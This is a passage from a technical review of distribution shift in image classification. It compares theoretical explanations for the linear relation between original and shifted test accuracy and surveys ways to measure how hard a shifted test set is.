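The TopImages result is slightly at odds with the model. Choosing the images that annotators most readily agree on should remove many difficult ones, narrow the spread and raise the probit slope above one, but the slope for the 64 networks is 1.00. Perhaps agreement among people is a poor measure of difficulty for networks, or perhaps the new images varied more in other ways. Accuracies alone are not enough to tell, because they determine only the ratio of σ₂² + 1 to σ₁² + 1, not either spread. Measuring the spreads requires scoring individual images.

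Recht and colleagues warn that readers should not take the model as "the true explanation". They chose Φ partly because it simplifies the calculation, and many other increasing functions would be plausible. The normal distribution of difficulty is also an assumption, and some shifts clearly violate it. If someone blacked out a fifth of the original images at random, every classifier would keep about 80% of its accuracy, apart from lucky guesses. Plotting new accuracy against original accuracy would then give a straight line with a slope of 0.8 in percentage points, but a curve on the probit scale.

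### A Gaussian model of classification

Miller and colleagues derive a probit line from the distribution of the inputs. Their task has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Inputs from class +1 scatter around a centre c and inputs from class −1 around −c, with normal noise of standard deviation η in each of d directions. The shift multiplies the centre by α and the noise by γ, and also moves the centre a distance β in a random direction Δ.

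A linear classifier calculates a score w·x from the input x and its own weights w, and answers with the sign of the score. For class +1, the score has an average of w·c and a standard deviation of η‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The probit of the original accuracy is the ratio of these two numbers, so

z₁ = w·c/(η‖w‖)

z₂ = (α/γ) × z₁ + β(w·Δ)/(γη‖w‖).

The last term nearly vanishes because, in many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen without knowledge of it. With 100,000 dimensions, β = 0.5 and γ = η = 1, the term is below 0.0043 with 95% probability, by the theorem of Miller and colleagues. The classifiers therefore lie near a line through the origin with slope α/γ.

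In a simulation with α = 0.7 and γ = 1, logistic and ridge regressions followed this line as predicted, and so did nearest-neighbour classifiers, which the theorem does not cover. On this line, a classifier with 70% original accuracy scores 64% on the shifted set, and one with 90% scores 82%.

A weaker signal (smaller α) or more noise (larger γ) lowers the probit slope, so for classifiers that do better than chance, a harder test set always has a probit slope below one. This doesn't match the rebuilt test sets, where the probit slopes are near one and the intercepts of the harder sets are negative. The comparison is loose because the model has only two classes.

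### The apparent conflict with the covariance theory

The Gaussian model also seems to contradict Tripuraneni and colleagues. If γ is 1.5 and α is 1, the variance rises by a factor of 2.25 in every direction except along c, where it rises by less because the signal contributes part of the variance. The direction of c has the most variance in the training data, so the shift is hard in the covariance sense. The rule for hard shifts requires a slope of at least one, but the probit slope here is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

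Much of the conflict disappears once both theories use the same measure of error. Treat the score as a prediction of the label, +1 or −1. If its average for class +1 is m and its standard deviation is n, then

original squared error = (1 − m)² + n²

shifted squared error = (1 − αm)² + (γn)².

Accuracy depends only on the ratio m/n, while squared error depends on m and n separately. The table compares a weaker and a better classifier under the shift with α = 1 and γ = 1.5. In both rows, accuracy rises from 84.1% to 97.7% on the original test set and from 74.8% to 90.9% on the shifted one.

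| Difference between the two classifiers | Probit slope | Slope in percentage points | Squared-error slope | Squared-error slope after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less noise: n falls from 1 to 0.5, with m = 1 | 0.67 | 1.19 | 2.25 | 1.00 |
| More signal: m rises from 0.5 to 1, with n = 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.19 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The last column shows results for the shifted inputs divided by 1.5. This restores the original noise level and, when the inputs have many dimensions, almost restores the original total variance. Rescaling changes the squared errors but none of the accuracies.

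The same classifiers on the same test sets thus have a slope of 0.67 by one measure and 2.25 by another. All the squared-error slopes in the table are at least one, so none contradicts the rule for hard shifts. Unlike the two accuracy slopes, the squared-error slope also depends on whether the better classifier has less noise or more signal. In the theory of Tripuraneni and colleagues, the models differ only in their number of random features. Adding features mostly reduces random variation in the predictions, so the row with less noise is closer to their theory.

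The theories also make different assumptions about labels. Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the relation between inputs and labels stays fixed under the shift. In the Gaussian model, noisier inputs are less reliable evidence of their class, so the relation changes unless α equals γ².

The Gaussian model produces a common line because the noise is equally strong in every direction. Suppose instead that a strong direction has a class average of 2 and a variance of 4, while a weak direction has a class average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. A classifier that uses only the strong direction and one that uses only the weak direction both score 84%. If a shift adds noise with a variance of 1 in both directions, the first drops to 81% and the second to 67%, so original accuracy alone no longer predicts shifted accuracy.

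Such noise is a hard shift in the covariance sense, because it increases the variance of weak directions by the largest factor. Under the covariance theory, models that differ only in width fall on a steep line. Miller and colleagues derive no common line for linear classifiers in general, and they mention ridge penalties as one way to make some of these classifiers more robust.

Their experiment on CIFAR-10 supports this. When they added noise of equal strength in all directions to the images, the linear fit had an R² of 0.44. When they added noise of similar magnitude with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, R² rose to 0.93. A shift that changes the relative variance of different directions can therefore disrupt the linear trend across a varied group of models, so that the rule for hard shifts has no meaningful slope to predict.

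Classifiers can also deviate from the line if the displacement Δ depends on them. An adversary who knows their weights can choose a direction that lowers the accuracy of some much more than others. Additional training data may contain information about the direction, in which case models trained on it may end up above the line.

### Profiles of single examples

The skill model and the Gaussian model describe images that nobody has measured individually. In *Deconstructing Distributions* (2022), Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues measure individual images by training the same type of network many times, testing it at many stages of training and recording how often it gets each image right at each level of overall accuracy. The resulting curve is the image's accuracy profile.

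Shifted accuracy at a given original accuracy is the average height of the shifted images' profiles, so the slope of the trend at that point is the average slope of those profiles. For the original test set, this average is one by definition, so the trend for a shifted test set has a slope above one wherever its images' profiles are steeper, on average, than those of the original images. Unlike the contested-share formula, this relation doesn't require the contested images to behave alike.

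Kaplun and colleagues sort profiles into four types. Easy images have profiles close to 100% throughout, and hard images have profiles close to zero. The profile of a compatible image roughly follows overall accuracy. A non-monotone profile falls in places, by more than ten percentage points in total. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. ImageNet-R is the ImageNet Rendition test set, and ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of ImageNet classes.

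| Test set | Easy | Compatible | Hard | Non-monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 8.6% | 47.6% | 18.9% | 24.9% |
| ImageNetV2 | 5.3% | 39.4% | 30.4% | 24.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 2.1% | 18.7% | 54.1% | 25.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Under 1% | 9.4% | 74.5% | 15.9% |
| ImageNet-A | About 0% | About 0% | 85.3% | 14.7% |

On the harder test sets, hard images replace mainly compatible ones. This resembles the severe corruption in the first table, which has a slope below one, but ImageNetV2's slope in percentage points is 1.11. The range of accuracies explains much of the difference, because the profiles start early in training, when accuracy is low, while the 1.11 comes from fully trained networks. If the probit line for ImageNetV2 continues down to 10% original accuracy, its average slope in percentage points between 10% and 70% is about 0.86.

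The shares of the four types do not determine the slope exactly. If compatible images had a slope of one and all others had a slope of zero, the original ImageNet test set would have an average slope of 0.476 instead of one, so images in the other groups must also become easier as models improve. The four types only roughly describe the profiles, which contain the information needed to calculate a slope.

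### Images on which better models do worse

About a quarter of the original ImageNet images have non-monotone profiles. One such image is labelled "Dalmatian" but also contains a soccer ball. Only the more accurate networks recognise the ball, which makes them less likely to predict "Dalmatian". Ambiguous or wrong labels explain only some of these profiles.

Falling profiles are impossible in the skill and difficulty model because the probability Φ(s − t) rises with skill for every image. In this model, images have the same order of difficulty for every classifier. Kaplun and colleagues prove both properties, so the falling profiles of real images contradict the model. They also prove that profiles never fall under Bayesian inference if its initial assumptions are correct. Falling profiles may therefore point to a flaw in how networks learn.

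ImageNet and ImageNetV2 contain the same share of non-monotone images, so these images may affect both accuracies in a similar way. The skill model could then describe the overall trend reasonably well even if it is wrong about many individual images.

A test set made only of such images reverses the trend. Kaplun and colleagues built one, CIFAR-10-Neg, from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 and includes images from ImageNet. To avoid wrong and ambiguous labels, they kept only images that a CLIP model, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, classified correctly. They then trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and chose the 100 images in each class whose profiles fell the most.

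As a standard network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rises from 60% to 80%, its accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg falls by almost 20 points, so the slope is about −1. The researchers selected the images using only ResNet-18. The trend also reverses for DenseNet-121, a different type of network, so the result isn't due only to the network used for selection. But it does depend on deliberately selecting the images, so it isn't evidence that ordinary shifts have negative slopes.

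CIFAR-10-Neg violates Mania and Sra's closeness condition. Images that a weaker network gets right and a better one gets wrong are uncommon in the original test set but very common in the new one. The slope turns negative once these images outnumber those that only the better network gets right.

The slope also depends on how the models were trained. For networks pre-trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg rises with accuracy on CIFAR-10. For ResNet-18, pre-training also increases the share of compatible images in the CIFAR-10 test set from 42% to 87%. Neither a difficulty score attached to each image nor the covariance definition of a hard shift can predict both a negative slope for one group of models and a positive slope for another, because both describe only the test inputs.

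### Observations that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test the skill model against the covariance theory by drawing two shifted test sets from one pool of images, with the same average difficulty and input covariance but different spreads of difficulty. According to the skill model, the set with the wider spread should have the lower probit slope. In the covariance theory, difficulty has no separate role, so the squared-error slopes should be equal.

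In the opposite experiment, the two sets would have the same distribution of difficulty, but one would have more of its variance in directions where the training data varies little. The covariance theory predicts a steeper squared-error slope for that set among models that differ only in width, while the skill model predicts the same probit slope for both sets. In either experiment, researchers would have to estimate difficulty using models other than the ones they test, because otherwise the way they selected examples could produce the result.

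A two-class task would distinguish the skill model from the Gaussian one. Suppose a classifier with 90% original accuracy scores 80% on the shifted set. If the spread of difficulty is unchanged, the skill model subtracts a constant from every probit and predicts 97.0% for a classifier with 99% original accuracy. The Gaussian model multiplies every probit by a constant and predicts 93.7%. With 10,000 test images, sampling error is well below this 3.3-point difference.

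## Defining and measuring how hard a shift is

To distinguish between the explanations, experiments need a numerical measure of how hard a test set is. Researchers have derived such measures from annotators, trained networks and image statistics, but these measures often rank the same test sets differently.

### What a measure has to do

To test the rule for hard and easy shifts, researchers have to classify each shift as hard or easy before they see the slopes. Otherwise they can adjust the definition of "hard" until it matches the slopes. They should also measure difficulty using something other than the models whose slopes they fit, or the same answers will determine both the difficulty and the slope.

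A good measure also separates harder examples from unfamiliar ones. A photograph of a mug can be too blurred for anyone to recognise, whatever their training. Another may show a mug clearly but from below, an angle missing from the training set. Models may get both wrong, but more varied training data would help only with the view from below. The skill model is about the difficulty of examples, while the covariance definition is about their familiarity, since it compares test inputs with training inputs.

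The accuracy drop fails as a measure of how hard a shift is because it is nearly circular. If models approach 100% accuracy on both test sets together, any drop already implies a slope above one, so observing both is not evidence for a theory. The link is looser for models far from 100%, and Vendrow and colleagues found almost no relation between drop and slope for generated images. Even there, the drop cannot test the covariance rule, because a shift can be hard in the covariance sense and still lower the error.

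Measuring the accuracy drop on a separate group of models helps only a little. Image classifiers make similar mistakes, so the second group would mostly repeat the first group's mistakes.

### Selection frequency and its bias

Selection frequency doesn't depend on any classifier, but it doesn't measure how easy a test set is very well. All three versions of ImageNetV2 had higher average selection frequencies (0.73, 0.85 and 0.93) than the original test set (0.71), yet models lost accuracy on the first two.

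*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces much of this puzzle to noise in the measured selection frequencies. Suppose seven of ten workers select an image. Its measured frequency is 0.7, but its true frequency, the share among all possible workers, may be higher or lower. Which is more likely depends on the image's source. The Flickr candidates included many poor examples of their class, so a candidate measured at 0.7 is often a weaker image that happened to score well. The original images had already passed ImageNet's own selection, so the same measurement is more likely to be too low.

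A simple model by Engstrom and colleagues shows the size of the effect. True frequencies follow a Beta(α, β) distribution among the candidates and a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution among the original images, where the beta family is a flexible set of distributions between 0 and 1. With α = β = 2, the averages are 0.5 and 0.6. After seven selections out of ten, the expected true frequency is 0.64 for a candidate and 0.67 for an original image. If n workers judge each image and the researchers match the readings, the new test set has the distribution

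n/(n + α + β) × original + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × candidates.

With ten workers, 29% of the new test set is distributed like the unfiltered candidates. With 40 workers, the share falls to 9%, and it reaches zero only with infinitely many workers.

The average of 0.73 for MatchedFrequency could not reveal this, because it was calculated from the same readings used to choose the images. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching fair coins with two-headed ones. If someone flips every coin ten times and keeps only the fair coins that always landed heads, the two piles have identical records, and new flips are needed to tell them apart.

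They therefore collected new judgments, 40 per image, for all of MatchedFrequency and part of the original test set. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, compared with 71% and 73% earlier. The new images had been two points higher and were now 4.5 points lower. Both averages rose, probably because the team screened the workers and changed the mix of images in each grid. Selection frequencies are therefore comparable only within one round of annotation.

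The original annotations contain the same bias. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points. They also split the annotations, using five per candidate for the matching and holding out the rest. The five used for matching overestimated the average frequency in the held-out annotations by two to three points.

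To find out how much the bias had lowered accuracy, the team reweighted the new images so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original test set. They estimated the remaining drop in accuracy in three ways.

| Method | Average accuracy drop |
|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Treat the 40-worker frequencies as exact | 5.7 points |
| Estimate the remaining bias by leaving out one worker at a time | 4.6 points |
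| Model the true frequencies and their relation to accuracy | 3.6 points |

The last figure has a margin of 1.5 points. By this estimate, differences in selection frequency account for 8.1 of the 11.7 points. The slope in percentage points also fell, from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09. Images that annotators accept less readily may therefore account for most of the drop and nearly all of the slope's excess over one. The change in slope is less certain than the change in the drop because the two ranges for the slope overlap slightly.

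A corrected slope near one does not show which explanation is correct, because a drop of only 3.6 points also flattens the line to the corner where both accuracies are 100%. For a model with 70% original accuracy, that line would have a slope of 1.12, just outside the range.

Engstrom and colleagues remeasured only MatchedFrequency. Choosing images with high measured selection frequencies also favours images that measured too high by chance, so the averages of 0.85 for Threshold0.7 and 0.93 for TopImages must be somewhat too high. It is doubtful that this bias fully explains the lower accuracy on Threshold0.7. Remeasuring moved MatchedFrequency by 6.5 points relative to the original set, while Threshold0.7 had led the original set by 14 points. The bias could be larger for a set chosen by a high threshold, but only new annotations would show by how much.

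### Human accuracy and viewing time

Selection frequency measures how often people accept a label they are shown, which is a different task from naming the object themselves. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had five people label 1,000 images from the original test set and 1,000 from ImageNetV2, in mixed order, choosing from all 1,000 classes. Taori and colleagues cite this experiment.

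The five labellers, all members of the research team, first practised on other ImageNet images and wrote a guide to 431 of the classes. While labelling, they could look at 100 training images per class. They didn't practise on ImageNetV2, so practice hadn't made its images more familiar to them.

Shankar and colleagues also changed the scoring to multi-label accuracy, which counts a prediction as right if it matches any correct label for the image. A photograph of a desk may show a screen, a keyboard and a mug, which are all ImageNet classes, but it has only one official label. Three members of the team reviewed every distinct prediction that 72 models had made on about 40,000 images, and found more than one correct label for 18.2% of the original images.

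Each person's score changed by less than one point between the two test sets, from 0.5 points higher on the new set to 0.9 points lower. The models scored five to eight points lower on the new set. The table compares the average score of the five people with the scores of two networks, one of which was trained on a billion Instagram images. "Quick" images, about three quarters of each set, are those with a median labelling time of at most 60 seconds.

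| | All, original | All, ImageNetV2 | Quick, original | Quick, ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, average | 95.2% | 94.6% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% | 86.8% | 79.6% |
| Network trained on Instagram images | 95.5% | 89.6% | 96.2% | 92.3% |

Images that people label quickly are also easier for the networks, but most of the accuracy drop remains on these images. It shrinks from 5.9 to 3.9 points for the Instagram network and by only about one point for ResNet-50. The new images therefore have some property that lowers the networks' accuracy but hardly affects that of trained people, and unfamiliarity explains this better than difficulty does.

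This seems to clash with the lower selection frequencies of the new images, but differences between the two tasks could explain it. The Mechanical Turk workers judged 48 images at a time against one class, while the trained labellers had a guide, examples and as much time as they wanted, up to 40 minutes for one image. With that much help and time, an expert can correctly label an image that is much harder to recognise. An image whose official label is debatable would also have a low selection frequency without necessarily lowering multi-label accuracy. Finally, accuracies around 95% leave little room for differences to appear.

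The student experiment on CIFAR-10 provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The nine students averaged 0.8 points higher on the new images than on the old, with individual differences ranging from five points higher to four points lower. Recht and colleagues chose the images based on the models' mistakes, so the experiment provides little evidence about images that are hard for people and easy for models.

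Limiting the viewing time avoids the ceiling. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) propose measuring an image's difficulty by its minimum viewing time, the shortest flash people need to classify the object in it. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the exposures ranged from 17 milliseconds to 10 seconds, and the images came from ImageNet and ObjectNet, a test set of household objects photographed in unusual positions.

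Viewing times would suit the skill model well. They come from people rather than from the tested networks, and they give a distribution of difficulty, so researchers could calculate its spread as well as its average. Researchers would still have to assume that images that take people longer are also harder for networks, which the results on quick images only partly support.

### Scores from trained networks

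Networks can score every image in a large test set, which is too expensive with people. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, calculate a confusion score from M networks of the same type, trained from different random starting points. At each pass t through the training data, they average the probabilities that the networks assign to each class j of an image x, which gives pⱼ(x, t). The confusion score is the entropy of these averages, averaged again over all T passes:

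confusion score = (1/T) × Σₜ Σⱼ −pⱼ(x, t) × ln pⱼ(x, t).

If all networks are certain of the same class from the beginning, the score is zero. If half are certain of "cat" and half are certain of "dog", the score is ln 2, or 0.69. Equal probabilities for all ten classes give the maximum, 2.30. The calculation doesn't use the image's label.

Şimşek and colleagues used ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 to score how confusing CIFAR-10 and three related test sets are. CINIC-10, from which Kaplun and colleagues drew CIFAR-10-Neg, was the most confusing.

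| Test set | Mean confusion score | ResNet-18 accuracy after 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.357 | 83% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.550 | 71% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.538 | 69% |
| CINIC-10 | 0.640 | 57% |

The middle two are in the wrong order, since CIFAR-10.1 has a slightly higher confusion score but the networks classify it more accurately. The reversal is small and could be chance, but it could also arise because the score misses confident errors. The networks agree in classifying planes on water as "ship" and dogs with pointed ears as "cat", so these images get low confusion scores. Images with plainly wrong labels in the dataset do too.

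The score can also predict shifted accuracy without labels for the shifted images. Şimşek and colleagues divide the images into 40 bins by confusion score and calculate

predicted shifted accuracy = Σ (share of shifted images in the bin × original accuracy in the bin).

This assumes that images with the same score are alike whichever test set they come from. The prediction works best for CIFAR-10.1 and worst for CINIC-10, which Şimşek and colleagues attribute to CINIC-10's many wrong labels. Scores from the fifth pass alone gave the best predictions, but they found this by comparing the predictions with the true accuracies, so a test of the slope would have to choose the pass beforehand.

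An image can confuse the networks for different reasons, which the score does not distinguish. Some high-scoring images are grey or have an unusual background, and more varied training data might resolve the confusion. Others, such as planes with no visible wings or tail, lack any clear feature of their class. Researchers could tell the two kinds apart by training a second group of networks on more varied data and checking which scores fall.

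Prediction depth measures how many layers of a network an image must pass through before the network's prediction settles. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) proposed the measure. It attaches a nearest-neighbour classifier to each layer, which predicts the image's class from the training images with the most similar activity in that layer. The prediction depth is the first layer from which all the classifiers' predictions match the network's final prediction. The prediction may settle after two layers for an easy image and only at the last layer for a difficult one.

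Şimşek and colleagues object that it is unclear how to compare depths between networks with very different numbers of layers. The measure also has the same flaw as the confusion score, because the prediction for an image can settle early on the wrong answer.

### Item response models

Item response models, which psychologists developed for exams, estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test takers together. In a common version, a model with ability θ answers item i correctly with probability

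Pᵢ = 1/(1 + exp(−aᵢ(θ − bᵢ))).

Here bᵢ is the item's difficulty and aᵢ is its discrimination, which determines how sharply the probability rises with ability. The skill model of Recht and colleagues is nearly the same, but it uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one, gives every image the same discrimination, and assumes that difficulty follows a normal distribution.

Fitted difficulties lead directly to a slope. A small gain in ability raises the probability on item i in proportion to aᵢPᵢ(1 − Pᵢ), so on the percentage-point scale

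local slope = average of aP(1 − P) over shifted images ÷ average of aP(1 − P) over original images.

Suppose that all images have the same discrimination and that a model has a 90% chance of correctly classifying each image in the easier half of the original test set and a 50% chance for each image in the harder half, so its accuracy is 70%. One shift lowers the chance on the easier half to 50%, and another lowers the chance on the harder half to 10%. Both reduce accuracy to 50%, but the slope is 1.47 for the first shift and 0.53 for the second. Difficulty scores for individual images can distinguish these shifts even though the accuracy drop is the same.

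Fitting the model requires knowing which images in both test sets each of many classifiers got right. If the slope is measured on the same classifiers, the formula only restates the slope instead of predicting it. Researchers should therefore estimate difficulty and discrimination with one group of classifiers and predict the slope of another. Even then, a high difficulty could mean either that an image is unclear or that it is unlike the training data.

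An item response model can describe images that better models get wrong more often by giving them a negative discrimination. But like the skill model, it cannot describe images whose accuracy profiles rise in some places and fall in others.

Researchers use item response models on recent language benchmarks, mainly to reduce the number of questions needed. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), Hofmann and colleagues fitted one to earlier test results and used it to pick the questions best suited to each new model's ability. A question that nearly every model answers correctly helps little in measuring a strong model's ability, for the same reason that images with P near one add little to the slope.

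### Severity of a corruption

Researchers set the strength of an artificial corruption before testing any model, so severity levels avoid circularity. However, the levels only rank the strength of the same corruption. Level 4 fog is stronger than level 3 fog, but the difference between them may not equal the difference between levels 2 and 3, and level 3 fog is not necessarily as strong as level 3 noise.

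Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, show how much performance can change from one level of shift to the next. They added ten levels of noise to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and trained networks on clean images and images with the weakest noise. They then selected the networks that performed best at level 4 and tested them on stronger noise.

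| ResNet-50, training method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 97.8% | 92.4% | 76.5% |

Spectral decoupling discourages a network from relying on a few dominant features. It and standard training are almost equal at level 4 but about 22 points apart at level 6. The results vary considerably between training runs, especially for standard training at level 6. Still, a slope fitted at one level may not predict the next well, and a single line fits badly where models with equal accuracy separate like this.

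Severity also doesn't measure the directions in which inputs vary. Noise of equal strength in all directions is a hard shift in the covariance sense. Blur, although it lowers accuracy, is roughly an easy shift in that sense when measured in pixels, because it mostly removes fine detail. Fine detail varies less in photographs than broad patterns of light and dark, so blur reduces variance in directions where it is already low and leaves the high-variance directions nearly unchanged. Stronger blur makes the test set harder to classify but makes the shift easier in the covariance sense.

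### Covariance overlap from images or features

Testing the rule of Tripuraneni and colleagues directly requires rescaling the training and test sets to the same total variance, then estimating r/λ, the ratio of test to training variance, along every training direction.

The result depends on what counts as an input. Greyscale is the hard example in the plot by Tripuraneni and colleagues, but it doesn't fit the definition in raw pixels. In colour photographs, brightness varies much more than the differences between colour channels. Removing colour keeps the variance in brightness but sets the variance in those differences to zero. This makes r/λ positive for the strongest direction and zero for some weak ones, which is incompatible with a hard shift. The shift could still be hard in the features of a trained network, which are the numbers its last layers compute from an image. But those features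 depend on the network and its training data, so the measure would no longer describe the inputs alone.

Sampling error can also make it look as if a hard shift has occurred when the distribution has not changed. Suppose a network computes 2,048 independent features, each with variance 1, and researchers estimate the training covariance from 10,000 images. By chance, the estimated variances will range from about 0.30 to 2.11. New images from the same distribution have a variance close to 1 along each estimated direction, so r/λ falls from about 3.3 in the weakest direction to 0.47 in the strongest, as it would in a hard shift. As with the bias in selection frequency, this happens because researchers use the same noisy data to choose the directions and to estimate the variances.

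More training images reduce the error. With the more than one million images in ImageNet, the estimated variances would stay within about 8% of the true value. Dividing the shifted variance by the original test set's measured variance along the same directions, instead of by λ, is a further safeguard.

### Harder or different

A simple way to check whether a new test set differs from the old one is to train a network to tell them apart. Recht and colleagues trained networks to do this on 3,200 images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. On 800 other images, their best network was right 53.1% of the time (95% interval 49.6% to 56.6%), while guessing would give 50%.

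At first sight this seems to rule out a visible difference. But small differences in composition are enough for a large drop. Consider a rule that calls an image "original" if a given classifier gets it right and "new" if it gets it wrong. With equally many images from both sets, the rule is correct with probability

50% + (original accuracy − shifted accuracy)/2.

For a ResNet with an 8.3-point drop, the rule reaches only 54.2%, well within the interval. For the largest drop in the study, 15.4 points, it reaches 57.7%. The trained networks therefore probably missed part of the difference, although the rule has the advantage of using the labels.

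Training on some of the new images tests more directly whether they are hard because they are unfamiliar. Recht and colleagues added about 1,000 of them to one network's training set and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose from 84.9% to 85.1% in one run and 85.4% in another. One might expect a larger gain if unfamiliarity were the only difficulty, but the added images made up just 2% of the training data.

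CIFAR-10.2, which Lu, Nott and colleagues prepared for the paper *Harder or Different?*, allows a stronger version because it has 10,000 new training images as well as 2,000 test images. Researchers can train one network on 10,000 original images and another on the 10,000 new ones, then test each on both test sets. The next table gives hypothetical results.

| Training images | Original test set | New test set | Drop |
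|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| New | 76% | 74% | 2 points |

If the new images were only harder, both networks would lose the same amount of accuracy. If they were only unfamiliar, each network would do better on its own kind of image by the same margin. The average of the two drops, six points, estimates the effect of extra difficulty. Half the difference between them, four points, estimates the effect of unfamiliarity. These add up to the ten-point drop of the network trained on original images. Repeating the comparison with stronger and weaker networks would show which of the two effects changes with accuracy and so causes a slope different from one.

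When no new training set exists, researchers can split the drop statistically. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky propose such a decomposition in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023). They introduce a shared distribution made up of inputs that are reasonably common in both the original and the shifted data. If p(x) and q(x) are the probability densities of an input x in the two, the shared distribution weights it in proportion to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)). The rise in error is then the sum of three differences:

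- error on shared inputs with original labels − error on original inputs,
- error on shared inputs with shifted labels − error on shared inputs with original labels,
- error on shifted inputs − error on shared inputs with shifted labels.

The first difference is large when the shift makes difficult but familiar inputs more common. The second reflects a change in how labels relate to inputs, and the third reflects poor performance on inputs that are rare in the original data. For example, if a model's error is 20% on the original data, 24% on the shared inputs with original labels, 25% on the same inputs with shifted labels, and 30% on the shifted data, the ten-point rise splits into four, one and five points.

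Applying the decomposition to many models would also show how much each of the three differences contributes to the slope. On the percentage-point scale, the fitted slope equals one minus the sum of the slopes of these differences against original accuracy. A slope above one could then arise because better models handle difficult familiar images better, as in the skill model, or because they handle rare images better.

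The method needs labelled examples from both distributions and an estimate of how likely each input is to come from either. This likelihood is hard to estimate for photographs because no two are alike. Researchers usually have to rely on features, so inputs whose features look common may still be unfamiliar in ways the features leave out. The correction by Engstrom and colleagues is similar but narrower, because it matches the two test sets only on selection frequency.

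### Estimating the slope from agreement

All the measures so far concern what causes a slope. Testing the rule on many shifts also means measuring many slopes, and that normally requires expensive labels for the shifted images. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that agreement between models can replace those labels. Agreement is the share of images on which two classifiers give the same answer, right or wrong.

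The plot is like the usual one, except that each point is a pair of models. The horizontal axis shows the pair's agreement on original images and the vertical axis shows their agreement on shifted ones, both on the probit scale. Baek and colleagues compared the resulting lines with the accuracy lines for eight shifts, using 50 networks for ImageNetV2 and at least 150 for each of the others. fMoW contains satellite photographs, Camelyon17 tissue slides from different hospitals, and iWildCam pictures from wildlife cameras.

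| Shift | Accuracy slope | Agreement slope | R², accuracy | R², agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | 0.857 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | 0.839 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.946 | 0.972 | 0.997 | 0.993 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 0.834 | 0.870 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10, snow | 0.762 | 0.766 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
| fMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 |
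| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 |

In the first six rows, accuracy follows a line and agreement follows nearly the same line. In the last two, neither trend is close to linear, so a poor linear fit for agreement is a sign that the slope is unreliable. Baek and colleagues tested whether the slopes differ by refitting them on 1,000 random groups of ten models. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero only for CIFAR-10.2.

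The lines also predict accuracy. For an ImageNet model with 80% original accuracy, the agreement line predicts 70.7% on ImageNetV2 and the accuracy line predicts 68.7%. The predictions are further apart on CIFAR-10.2, at 87.6% and 83.6% for a model with 95% original accuracy.

This result holds only for neural networks. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, random forests and linear models, the agreement line has a different slope or intercept from the accuracy line. The match in both slope and intercept also goes beyond the random-feature theory of Lee and colleagues, in which only the slopes are equal. Agreement can estimate the slope without labels, but it cannot serve as an independent measure of hardness because it comes from the tested models.

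The six shifts in the table with a clear line provide evidence about the rule. All six make the test set harder for accurate models and have accuracy slopes below one on the probit scale. For CIFAR-10.1, the slope of 0.842 is also lower than the 0.96 calculated from the models of Recht and colleagues, probably because the two slopes come from different groups of models. In percentage points, the same CIFAR-10.1 line has a local slope of about 1.6 at an original accuracy of 95%. So for these shifts too, whether accuracy gains grow or shrink on the shifted data depends on the scale.

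### Choosing measures and testing the rule

No single measure meets both requirements, but several are useful in combination.

| Measure | Needs | Captures | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | Labels and tested models | Total effect on the models | Cause; nearly circular near 100% |
| Selection frequency | New annotations after the images are chosen | Doubtful or untypical images | Unfamiliarity to networks |
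| Human accuracy | Trained labellers | Images that even experts get wrong | Differences near the ceiling |
| Viewing time | Timed experiments with people | Grades of human difficulty | Difficulty specific to networks |
| Confusion score | Several networks, no labels | Disagreement between networks | Confident errors |
| Prediction depth | Access to a network's layers | How late an answer settles | Early errors; comparison between networks |
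| Item response difficulty | Labels and answers from many models | Average and spread of difficulty | Harder versus unfamiliar |
| Corruption severity | Control over the corruption | Order within one corruption | Comparison between corruptions |
| Covariance overlap | Many unlabelled images and a choice of features | Variance in weak and strong directions | Changes in labels |
| Training on both sets | A labelled training set from the new source | Harder versus unfamiliar | Which images are responsible |
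| Performance decomposition | Labels and inputs common to both sets | Familiar, relabelled and rare inputs | Inputs that features describe badly |
| Agreement between models | Unlabelled images and many networks | The slope itself | Hardness |

A test of the covariance rule could then proceed as follows.

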